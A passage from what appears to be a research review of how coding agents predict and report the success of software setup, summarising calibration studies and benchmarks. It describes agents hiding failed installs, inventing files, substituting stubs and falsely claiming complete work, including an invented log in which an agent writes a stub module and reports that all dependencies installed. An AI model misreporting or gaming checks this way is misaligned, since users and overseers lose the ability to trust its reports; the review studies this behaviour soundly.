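| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing a solution than after. This could be chance, because the intervals overlap heavily and every model was tested on the same 100 tasks. If the difference is real, a plausible-looking solution may distract the reviewer from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the solution depended on the exact name of an option in Chromium, the underlying browser engine. After reading a tidy patch, the reviewer raised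 the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The models' optimism does not come from favouring their own work. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT solved more tasks, which justifies part of both differences. Consulting several models would not have helped much. Before work began, all three made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

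Kaddour and colleagues then told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence from 39 to 26 points for GPT, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude, but raised the cost per review from \$0.23 to \$0.52. One patch for Open Library, an online book catalogue, added an identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it traced the data further and correctly found that a later function would still leave the field out.

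The instruction is meant to achieve that, but a reviewer could also lower every estimate by the same amount without finding any bugs. GPT's estimates fell almost uniformly, by 11 points on working patches and 12 on faulty ones. Claude's fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on faulty ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Searching for bugs may have helped these two distinguish faulty patches from working ones, although neither difference is statistically significant with so few tasks.

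If an agent merely lowers all its estimates, a formula can do the same job more cheaply. Platt scaling replaces each raw estimate $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a p + b)}}$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit outcomes that are already known. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it brought the expected calibration error down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. Kaddour and colleagues report this comparison only for GPT, where the prompt had added no information.

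The estimates are less useful than an error of 0.01 suggests. When the raw estimates barely separate good patches from bad ones, the fitted $a$ is close to zero and every patch receives a probability near the base rate of 35%. Those probabilities are calibrated, but they don't help in choosing which patches to check. Before rescaling, none of the prompts that Kaddour and colleagues gave before or after the agent's work, alone or combined, achieved a Brier score below 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

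Suvarna and colleagues got more encouraging results with terminal logs. For each task, they took 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had a model read the commands and output of each one and score it from 0 to 1. They instructed the model not to trust the agent's claims of success. They then checked whether the attempt with the highest score had passed.

| Who chooses among 32 attempts | TBLite, passed | Terminal-Bench 2.1, passed |
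|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

All three models chose clearly better than chance, and GLM-5.2 closed more than half the gap between random and perfect choice on both sets. On mlflow-register, GLM-5.2 picked the only successful attempt. Qwen3.5-9B, which had accepted nearly all the attempts on that task, chose no better than chance.

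The ranking was probably better partly because of the evidence available. A terminal log contains error messages, exit codes and test output, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer had a patch and a project it could not run. Choosing the best of 32 attempts at one task also differs from judging single attempts at 100 different tasks. The result is promising for setup work because failed installs usually leave traces in the log. Silent failures may not, and the models could not run an import to check. Very long logs also had a section removed after the opening, so the models could not have seen an error there.

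### Newer and larger models

The models that Kaddour, Barkan and their colleagues tested are now about a year old or older. In Barkan and colleagues' data on the short Python problems, each more capable Claude model was less overconfident than the one before, but the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. On SWE-bench Verified, models with reasoning switched on were no better at predicting their own success than models without it.

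The TBLite results, with similar estimates but different success rates, suggest that a more capable model can be less overconfident even if its estimates are no better at predicting which tasks will succeed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern on ordinary questions. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the Brier score improved from 0.191 to 0.149, but calibration error rose slightly, from 0.124 to 0.141. The newer model answered more questions correctly, but its confidence was no better a guide to which answers were correct. Both measures improved with Opus 4.6, to 0.103 and 0.069.

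*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the nearest evidence on coding for models released since mid-2026. In preliminary experiments, agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then guessed what share of the hidden tests they had passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently guessed too high, sometimes claiming scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points, but its programs scored 96.8%, compared with 82.0% for Sol's, so it had little room to guess too high. When both models failed badly at rebuilding the programming language PHP, with scores of 7% and 14.5%, each guessed about 70%.

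Tests outside coding show a similar split between developers:

- In mathematics, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 that proved suitable, it predicted a success rate of 61.7% and achieved 10.3%. Its AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were still useful for choosing which problems to try. Selecting problems by the model's own estimate favours those it overrates, which would widen the gap.
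- In question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident in the harder version of the test.
- In research planning, *rTaste* (2026) asked agents to forecast events in experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities that were too high, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low.

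In all of these tests, the recent OpenAI models tend to overestimate their success, while the newest Claude models are close to calibrated or tend to underestimate it. This suggests that language models are not inevitably overconfident. The tests don't establish how well either group would predict whether an install will succeed, because none of them asked for the probability of completing a coding task, and a model that underrates its finished programs may still overestimate its chances before it starts.

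### The environment's share of the error

All three main studies score the task as a whole, which hides what the agent was wrong about. For a task that needs a working environment, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{environment works}) \times P(\text{solution is right} \mid \text{environment works})$$

Suppose an agent expects the environment to work 95% of the time and its solution to be right in 74% of those cases, so its overall estimate is about 70%. If it succeeds at only 35% of such tasks, the environment may work as often as it expected, while its solutions are right only 37% of the time. Or its solutions may be as good as it expected, while the environment works only 47% of the time. The overall estimate and the success rate are the same in both cases, but the agent underestimated environment failures only in the second.

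On these benchmarks, the error probably lies mostly in the solutions, because the researchers prepare much of the environment in advance. SWE-bench tasks usually run in containers with the project's dependencies already installed, and Barkan and colleagues' prompt tells the agent that the repository is already in its working directory. Suvarna and colleagues start every attempt in a fresh container built for the task. OpenHands, one of the agent programs, needed a newer Python version than 49 of these containers had, so the researchers upgraded them beforehand, whereas a user's agent would have had to deal with that problem itself.

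Some terminal tasks still involve installing or configuring software, so environment failures surely account for part of the overconfidence that Suvarna and colleagues measured, but their results cannot show how much. They sorted failed runs into nine categories, such as repeating steps or stopping too early. All nine describe the agent's behaviour, so none would capture a missing system library. The models they tested also made their estimates without access to the machine, so they could not have checked for such a library first.

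Errors might be larger on an unprepared machine, where more can go wrong, but the models lowered their estimates for harder terminal tasks and might do the same here if they were told the machine was unprepared. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found that agents using specialised scientific models were better calibrated when they received more information about the task and how to run those models. That experiment also used environments with the necessary libraries already installed.

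*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating environment failures. The researchers made Terminal-Bench tasks impossible, for example by removing something the task needs, and kept the original versions for comparison. GPT-5.5, which had instructions for abandoning a task, identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible tasks. It identified the obstacle, gave up properly without inventing a result, and stated the correct reason in only 26. Many of the obstacles are not environment failures, since they include contradictory instructions and requests for data that never existed. The agent could also discover the obstacles while working. To measure whether agents foresee failed installs, researchers would have to restrict the obstacles to missing or incompatible software and ask the agent for a probability before it runs the first command.

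## What agents do and report after a setup step fails

After an install fails, an agent can diagnose and repair the error, run the same command again, or skip the step and continue the task. It can also replace the missing dependency with a similar package or with a stub, a dummy file that has the right name but does nothing useful. When it reports to the user, it can either say that the setup is incomplete or claim success.

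Most of these choices make sense in some situations. Rerunning a command often works after a network timeout, but it can't resolve a version conflict. A stub lets an agent test the rest of a program and does no harm as long as the user knows about it.

### One failed install, two reports

In this invented example, a project records sound with sounddevice, but the machine lacks PortAudio and the agent has no administrator rights.

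```
$ pip install -r requirements.txt
Successfully installed sounddevice-0.5.1
$ python -c "import sounddevice"
OSError: PortAudio library not found
$ apt-get install -y libportaudio2
E: Could not open lock file (13: Permission denied)
$ pytest -k "not audio"
41 passed, 6 deselected

Report: Setup is incomplete. The 41 tests that don't use audio pass.
I skipped 6 audio tests because PortAudio is missing and I lack
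permission to install it. An administrator needs to install
libportaudio2.
```

A second agent runs the same first three commands and sees the same two errors, but then continues differently:

```
$ echo "def rec(*args): return []" > sounddevice.py
$ python -c "import sounddevice"
$ pytest -k "not audio"
41 passed, 6 deselected

Report: All dependencies are installed and the tests pass.
```

Python looks in the current folder first, so the second import loads the stub and raises no error. The tests pass because the agent left out the six that use audio. The stub stays in the folder after the session ends, so if an administrator installs PortAudio a week later, the program will still load the stub and record nothing.

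### Recovering from errors

Errors are normal even in successful runs. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) classified about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs, in which eight models attempted 99 coding tasks. Runs that passed had 2.09 errors on average and runs that failed had 2.71. The difference in recovery was larger, with agents recovering from 95.0% of the errors in passing runs and 73.5% of those in failing runs. On average, a passing run therefore left about 0.10 errors unresolved, and a failing run about 0.72.

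Snorkel AI concludes that recovery, more than avoiding errors, separates success from failure. That is partly true by definition, since an error that nobody fixes can be the reason a run fails. The recovery rates for particular errors are more useful for judging installs:

| Error | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Dependency requirements not met | 100% |
| Service manager unavailable | 100% |
| No permission to execute a file | 96% |
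| Operating system blocks changes to its own Python | 93% |
| Program crash | 41% |
| Connection refused or host unreachable | 39% |
| Host name not found | 16% |

The last three rates are each based on only 31 to 39 errors, but the contrast is large and easy to explain. An agent can usually identify a missing dependency from the error message, and the fix is standard. An agent that can't reach a server often can't repair the connection, so its best remaining option is to stop and report the failure.

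"Recovered" here means that the agent got past the error. The resulting setup may not be what the user wanted, so an agent reporting honestly would mention workarounds like the following three. In one of Snorkel AI's examples, the agent couldn't install the package specified for Redis, a data store, so it installed a different one. In another, it had no service manager and started Redis by hand, so Redis may not restart with the machine. When the operating system blocked changes to its own Python, agents typically used a flag that overrides the block and can damage system software.

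Some agents keep trying without making progress. In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the failed runs of Terminal-World-32B, a model they had trained, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model solves 31.5% of these tasks in a single attempt. The researchers describe four kinds of failure but don't report how often each occurs.

Two of the four involve repetition. One task was to write a winning program for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other. The session grew too long for the model's context, the text it can take in at once, so the agent software replaced the history with a summary that left out the details of earlier attempts. The agent then announced a new strategy and wrote the same program that had just failed. On another task, the agent correctly saw that the terminal was stuck waiting for the end of a text input. It tried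 to close the input, then pressed Ctrl+C, and repeated both steps until time ran out. The first problem could easily affect installs, because build logs are long enough to push earlier errors out of the context.

The other two kinds involve weak checks. In one task, the agent had to remove layout warnings from a document by replacing words with synonyms from a list. It used words that weren't on the list, saw the warnings disappear, and reported that it had followed the list. In the other, it had to work out which text a set of machine instructions would trace. It instead searched the file for "emboss", found the label "Embossed text", and gave that as its answer. A passing import check can mislead an agent in the same way, because it tests something easier than what the user asked for.

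Anecdotal evidence suggests that current models have both problems. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports that early testers complained of unproductive loops and of tasks ending too soon. OpenAI believes some of those testers missed last-minute improvements.

### Whether agents report a failure

In *DeployBench*, agents ended 102 failed setups themselves and labelled 60 of them as successes. This is still the most direct evidence on installs. Studies of other tasks have larger samples and vary the conditions, so they give a better idea of when false reports occur.

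One condition is whether the failure comes with an error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could only get from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool always returned either an error or the status "ok" with a value that was missing, garbled or out of date. They counted a response as dishonest if it gave an unsupported value without a warning or declined for a made-up reason.

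When the tool returned an explicit error, none of the responses were dishonest. When it returned "ok", the rate of dishonest responses was 45.3% if "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 23.3% if the value was garbled, 8.1% if the result was empty and 3.5% if the reply broke off early. If installs work the same way, agents should report most failures that produce an error, and silent failures should cause most of the false reports.

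An earlier study gives reason to doubt the first half of that prediction. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing:

| Obstacle | Failure not reported, average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
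| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Here the broken tools did return error messages, but most agents still gave an answer without mentioning the failure. The difference probably comes from the alternatives the agents had. An agent can't guess the balance of a fictional account, but Guo and colleagues often asked questions with fixed answer options, and their agents could search the web, so they could still produce a plausible answer. When the researchers removed the required answer format for three of the models, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. An agent setting up software usually has substitutes too, such as another version, another package or a stub.

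The agents also made substitutions without saying so. In a fifth type of task, the requested file was unreadable, but a file with a similar name was in the same folder. On average, agents answered from the second file without mentioning the switch in 53.6% of cases. When the file to download didn't exist, they wrote one themselves in 45.0% of cases without disclosing that they had invented it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results varied widely. GPT-5 reported the problem every time a file didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training against deception, but it hid 62.5% of the failures caused by the broken reading tool.

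### Reports of skipped work

An agent's report can be false even when nothing has broken. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced OverclaimBench, in which agents review a folder of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. The files fit into each model's context, every tool works, and the researchers prompt the agent to explain how it scoped its review. They then compare the report with the log, leniently counting a file as opened if the agent saw a single line that appears in no other file.

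Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. They claimed to have read everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

The ranking of models depends on whether researchers count omissions as well as false claims. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%, for a misleading total of 75.6%. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the review's completeness, but it claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete ones. That was still the lowest misleading total, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest at 96.2%. A measure for setup reports should likewise count a report as misleading if it lists the packages the agent installed but omits the one it couldn't install.

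Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

OverclaimBench is more relevant to agents that skip a setup step than to agents whose command has failed. Its rates are higher than users should generally expect, because the researchers designed the scenarios to demand thoroughness after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A skipped install may also be harder to hide than an unread file, since the program may not start.

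OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, both models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception".

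Models can also report false obstacles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given a neutral prompt, declined about 1.7% of Sethi and colleagues' requests by citing a restriction that didn't exist.

### How often a success report is false

Most of these figures are shares of failed or incomplete runs. But a user reading a success report needs to know what share of success reports are false, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

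In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), eight families of models handled 9,876 simulated customer-service cases and failed in 1,730. In 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent told the customer that it had done the job. If the agents also reported success in all 8,146 cases where they succeeded, only about 7% of their success reports were false. In *DeployBench*, where most setups failed, about half of the success reports were false in runs that the agents ended themselves. So even if two agents are equally honest about failure, a user should trust success reports less from the one that fails more often.

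The share of failures reported as successes also varied with the setting. It was 45% for airline cases, 47% for retail and 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so checking may not fully explain the lower rate. Advani also examined coding agents that carry out tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. Of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded an outcome, it recorded success in 75.8%. This figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent recorded nothing. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

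*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions of everyday use from 1,639 software projects. It used GPT-5.4 to find and classify episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of 16,118 such episodes, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim that something worked or was finished. Typically, the agent said that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had failed.

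That comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. The true rate of false reports could be higher or lower, because developers who quietly fix a problem or never notice it leave no objection in the log, and because the sample includes only developers who chose to make their sessions public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses a narrower count and finds severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

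Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became less frequent, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. When Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents in the terminal, the increase in that share was not statistically significant in either group. Part of the overall increase may come from a shift towards terminal sessions, where inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 26.66% of episodes, against 20.36% in editors.

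Problems with commands and paths, the closest category to environment failures, made up only 2.87% of episodes. Among episodes with a visible resolution, agents fixed about 20% of these problems without being told, compared with 3% of problems overall. Tang and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the terminal, which often exposes such errors at once. Many more environment failures probably never became episodes, because the agent repaired them before the developer had reason to object.

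### Three explanations of a false report

An agent may wrongly report success because it never checked, because it misread the output, or because it left out a failure it knew about. An agent that never checked or misread the output may believe the install worked and so be overconfident, but one that leaves out a known failure may have an accurate estimate and still mislead the user. A high rate of false reports is therefore not enough to show that agents are overconfident.

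You can often tell from a log that an agent never checked its work. In the AdaLoRA run in *DeployBench*, the agent checked only partially, by testing a toy model. In the app tasks, Advani found that agents that falsely claimed success tended to look up information but change nothing.

OverclaimBench is harder to interpret. The logs show that the agents skipped files, and each agent had its own record of what it had opened. False claims of completeness were roughly equally common whether the agent had seen under a tenth of the material or almost all of it. Miscounting therefore explains little, since it should mostly produce false claims in runs that missed only a few files. The agents may have ignored the record or misrepresented it, and Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent.

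Gemini's false answers in the bank-balance experiment seem to come more from not checking the tool's result than from being unable to read it. They disappeared when the tool returned a clear error, which is consistent with misreading. But when Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before it answered, dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Gemini could evidently recognise unusable data in most cases, but often didn't do so unless the prompt made it decide whether the data was usable.

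The best evidence that agents leave out what they know comes from what they write and do before the report. In one run by Guo and colleagues, the log contains the line "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose of a medicine. The researchers chose ten such runs as illustrations, so they show that this happens but not how often. The invented files are stronger evidence, because an agent that writes its own file under the name of one it couldn't download has almost certainly noticed that the download failed. Likewise, the second agent in the sounddevice example had no reason to write a stub for a package that worked. But if an agent's history has since been shortened to a summary, the error may no longer be in it when the agent reports.

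Without a trace of this kind, researchers usually can't tell whether an agent misread a failure or left it out of its report. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports, even with access to the conversation and the commands. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that many false reports could be honest mistakes. They gave four language models the complete logs of 300 runs that had failed an automatic test and asked whether the agent had completed its task. By majority vote, the models judged 67.7% of the runs complete. Some of the tests may have been too strict, but the models often found no failure in the logs even though they were not judging their own work.

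## Why predictions might lean towards success

An agent that honestly expects too much success must get that expectation from somewhere, and one candidate is the text it learned from. Tutorials and README files usually give a command and go straight on to the next step, as if the command had worked. According to the training-text hypothesis, agents became optimistic by learning from such pages. The hypothesis has four premises:

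1. Documentation mostly shows commands followed by success, or by no result at all.
2. Models learn that pattern as an expectation about what commands do.
3. Later training does not remove the expectation.
4. The expectation affects what agents predict and do on real machines.

There is good evidence that tutorials follow this pattern. The evidence for the other premises is indirect, and several rival explanations predict similar optimism.

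### How often published instructions work

In *Docable*, Mirhosseini and Parnin (2020) collected 663 tutorials on installing and configuring software under Ubuntu Linux. They sorted the 787 code blocks in a sample of 40 tutorials by type. Of these, 573 were commands, 111 were text to put into files, and 93 were command output. A model trained on these tutorials therefore gets about one block of output for every six blocks of commands.

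The researchers then ran the tutorials on fresh virtual machines. When they pasted in all 14,876 blocks unchanged, only 13% succeeded, partly because many tutorials stalled at a question such as "Do you want to continue?". Automatically answering yes raised the rate to 26%. Both figures understate how often commands succeed, because the program also tried to run file contents and sample output as if they were commands.

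They therefore marked by hand what to do with each block in the 40 sampled tutorials. This time 343 of 656 blocks worked (52.3%), but no tutorial ran from start to finish. Some had missing steps or dead links, and others depended on the state of the reader's machine, so they work on some machines and fail on others. For example, instructions for installing the package steam left out `apt-get update`, which refreshes the machine's list of available packages.

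Other published code often fails too. Horton and Parnin (2018), in *Gistable*, ran 10,259 short Python programs from GitHub in a clean container. Only 24.4% ran as they were, and 52.4% stopped with an import error, usually because a package was missing. The researchers then installed packages with the same names as the imports, which is what many developers try first. This got 46% of the programs with import errors past that error, but only 24% then ran to the end.

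Research code also needs repairs. For *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), Muttakin, Mondal and Roy spent about 650 hours on 100 software packages that accompany papers from a leading conference. They got 40 to run fully, 13 of them without changes. *On the Executability of R Markdown Files* (2024) reports that 65% of R Markdown files, which combine text with R code, did not run even after the researchers' best efforts. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), two of 19 notebooks ran and gave the expected results. Missing data files stopped 11 of the others, so not all of these failures come from installs.

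In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) tried to install and run 15,817 Python notebooks that came with dependency files. (A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines text, code and the code's output.) All the declared dependencies installed for 10,388 of the notebooks, or 66%, and only 1,203 of those then ran without an error. An agent that gave each of these installs a 95% chance of success would be overconfident by 29 percentage points. The 66% comes from published research code, some of it old, and the rate could be higher for projects with active maintainers.

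These studies show how often published instructions fail for later readers. They don't show what a model learns from the instructions, because the model trains on the text without the record of those failed attempts. Many people who published instructions probably ran their code successfully on their own machines.

### Failures in training data

Notebooks store the output of the author's last run, including any error, so they can be used to count roughly how often code in a real training collection succeeded or failed. Wang, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?*, examined 1,020,540 Python notebooks from The Stack, a collection of public code for training models, and found at least one saved error in 10.67% of them. On Kaggle, a competition site where people share finished work, the share was 2.61%.

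In Samuel and Mietchen's study, by contrast, 88% of the notebooks stopped with an error on a new machine, even though their dependencies had installed. The two collections differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Saved notebooks very probably understate how often code fails away from the author's machine. Install problems also cause only some of the saved errors. In a sample of 746 crashes in machine-learning notebooks, about a third were general Python bugs, and the environment caused 28% of those.

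Developers remove more failures when they prepare the data. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes this process for StarCoder2, a family of open models for code:

- Its Kaggle notebooks come without any output.
- In other notebooks, the developers merged neighbouring code blocks and kept only the last block's output, so an error from an earlier block disappears.
- They dropped proposed code changes that nobody had approved or merged, and any with the word "dependency" in the title.
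- They kept plain text files only if the name suggested something like a README or a list of requirements. A build log saved as `build.txt` would not qualify.

The developers chose these rules to remove low-quality text and don't report how many failures went with it.

But training data also contains a lot of text about failure, because people write to issue trackers and question sites when something breaks. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the training set for the first StarCoder models has 54 GB of GitHub issues, compared with 13 GB of notebooks and 783 GB of code. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes an open dataset that includes Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. Issues can contain long build logs. The StarCoder2 developers cut long comments to 100 lines but kept the last 20, where the error message often is.

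The claim that commands usually succeed may be true of tutorials but not of training text as a whole. Issue trackers, for instance, are biased towards failure, because people rarely open an issue to report that an install worked. The hypothesis that training text leads models to expect success would then hold only if models learn a separate expectation for each kind of text.

Suppose a command fails 30% of the time on users' machines. It appears 900 times in tutorials, where it never fails, and 100 times in issues, where it fails 80 times, so it fails in 8% of all mentions. A model that has learned both kinds of text will expect almost no failures in a session that reads like a tutorial and 80% in one that reads like an issue, instead of the true 30%. An agent's session often begins with a README and a list of commands, so it may resemble a tutorial until the first error message appears.

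### How a strong expectation outweighs a warning

In their first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of text, so they should learn how often commands succeed in a given kind of text. Some results from program analysis are consistent with this. Marinov and colleagues found that models relied on what they had learned in training even when the prompt gave them different rules. Bayer and colleagues found that a model detected more violations when they trained it only on examples with a proven bug, and that adding bug-free examples made the results worse.

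Robotics provides the closest parallel. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, tested models that generate a video of what a robot will do, starting from an image of the scene and an action. They suggest that such a model combines two parts:

$$p(v \mid o, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o)\; p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o, a)$$

Here $o$ is the starting image, $a$ the action and $v$ the video. The first part is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is what the action changes. If nearly all the training videos show success, the first part can outweigh clear signs that this action will fail.

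The same arithmetic applies to an install. Suppose the log contains a warning that is five times as common before failures as before successes. An agent that starts from a 95% chance of success has odds of 19 to 1, and the warning reduces them to 3.8 to 1, or 79%. An agent that starts from 66%, the figure in the notebook study, ends at about 28%, so it now expects the install to fail even though it gave the warning the same weight as the first agent did.

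To test the robot models, Yang and colleagues changed successful actions so that they should fail, for example by making the grip too weak or releasing the object too early. They then measured how often the video showed the failure. They tested one family of models, DreamDojo, before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot:

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Failing actions shown as failures |
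|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| The same, after further training | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| The same, after further training | 92.0% | 12.8% |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lean towards success to training data made up mostly of successes. The smaller model's results support this, because training made it much better at ordinary tasks and worse at showing failures. The larger model showed few failures to begin with, and further training did not change that. The samples appear to be small, since nearly all the published scores are multiples of 1/39. The smaller model therefore probably showed 19 failures correctly before training and nine after.

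The researchers did not train a version on more failures, which would have tested their explanation directly. The comparison with coding agents is also limited because robot recordings contain few failures, whereas language models were trained on millions of complaints about software.

### Rival explanations

At least five causes could make coding agents expect success too often. Developers often fine-tune agents only on recorded runs that succeeded. Agents practise in containers where the usual packages are already installed. Developers may reward finishing a task more than admitting that it can't be done, and people who rate answers may prefer confident ones. An agent may also not know what is on the machine. These causes can act together, but each would produce a somewhat different pattern of errors.

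| Explanation | Where optimism should appear | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | In the model before any later training, and most in sessions that read like tutorials | Presenting the same command in a bug report |
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | After fine-tuning, mainly about whole tasks | Keeping failed runs in the data |
| Prebuilt containers | After practice, about the packages those containers hold | Practice on bare machines |
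| Rewards for finishing | Mainly in final reports | Rewarding honest reports of failure |
| Preference for confident answers | In stated probabilities more than in decisions | Scoring answers for calibration |
| Ignorance of the machine | Before the agent inspects it, and only on machines with less software than usual | One command that checks |

Some evidence suggests that documentation is at most part of the cause. Overconfidence also appears in mathematics, where install guides can hardly matter. Recent OpenAI models tend to be overconfident, while the newest Claude models generally aren't. OpenAI and Anthropic probably train on much of the same public text, so the difference is more likely to come from later training or private data.

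Training in containers with preinstalled software could explain why agents assume that particular software is present. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes how Nvidia's researchers generated training tasks for terminal agents. They used nine shared container images instead of building one for every task. The data science image includes pandas and scikit-learn, and the security image includes cryptography libraries. Agents can still install more, but one that trains in the data science image may learn that pandas is always available. Researchers could test this by checking whether agents assume that packages in the training images are present more often than they assume it of equally popular packages that the images lack.

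The preference explanation implies that a model has a realistic estimate of its chances but states a higher one. The first part is plausible. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that linear probes, simple predictors that read a model's internal activity, could predict before the model produced any output whether it would succeed at mathematics and coding problems. So the model's internal activity contains some information about its chances, but the researchers needed known outcomes to extract it, and the model may be unable to use it when asked for an estimate. However, when Barkan and colleagues offered models paid work, the models' decisions followed their stated estimates, which would be surprising if the models had more realistic estimates and were only overstating them.

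The simplest explanation for failures caused by missing system libraries is that the agent doesn't know what is installed on the machine. Vangala and Malik attribute these failures to training text, but they did not test that, and the agents repaired every such failure once they had seen the error. A build file also can't express a 70% chance that OpenSSL is installed, so an agent may rely on the library without being sure it is there. Only a stated probability would show whether the agent had considered that the library might be missing.

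Ignorance can't fully explain the lean towards success. A calibrated agent that knows little about a task should give an estimate near the base rate. Gemini 3 Pro may not have known the base rate on SWE-bench Pro, but that uncertainty should have made its average estimate less extreme than 99%.

### Training with and without failed runs

Developers have tested whether to include failed runs in training data, but their aim was to make agents more successful. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, says that failed installs and version conflicts are underrepresented in training data and that keeping only successful runs can remove these failures. In *Meta-Task* (2026), for example, a run had to pass its tests and then a quality check by a language model. The quality check reduced the data from 5,004 runs to 3,221 and raised the trained agent's success rate by 3.3 points.

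Even successful runs contain failed commands, as Snorkel AI's sample showed. A model trained on such runs gets many examples of commands failing, but the agent nearly always fixes the problem. This should make the model more overconfident about whole tasks than about single commands. The measurements fit this pattern. Predictions about single commands in *GlobeBench* lean only slightly towards success, while overconfidence on whole coding tasks is large. The difference could also have other explanations, such as whole tasks giving an agent more ways to go wrong.

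The results of leaving out failed runs conflict:

| Training data | With failed runs | Successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's generated tasks | 12.4% (264,207 runs) | 5.1% (83,448 runs) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, easier tasks | 56.0 (35,100 runs) | 56.4 (25,400 runs) |
| *Terminal-Universe*, harder tasks | 53.2 (7,100 runs) | 55.4 (3,500 runs) |

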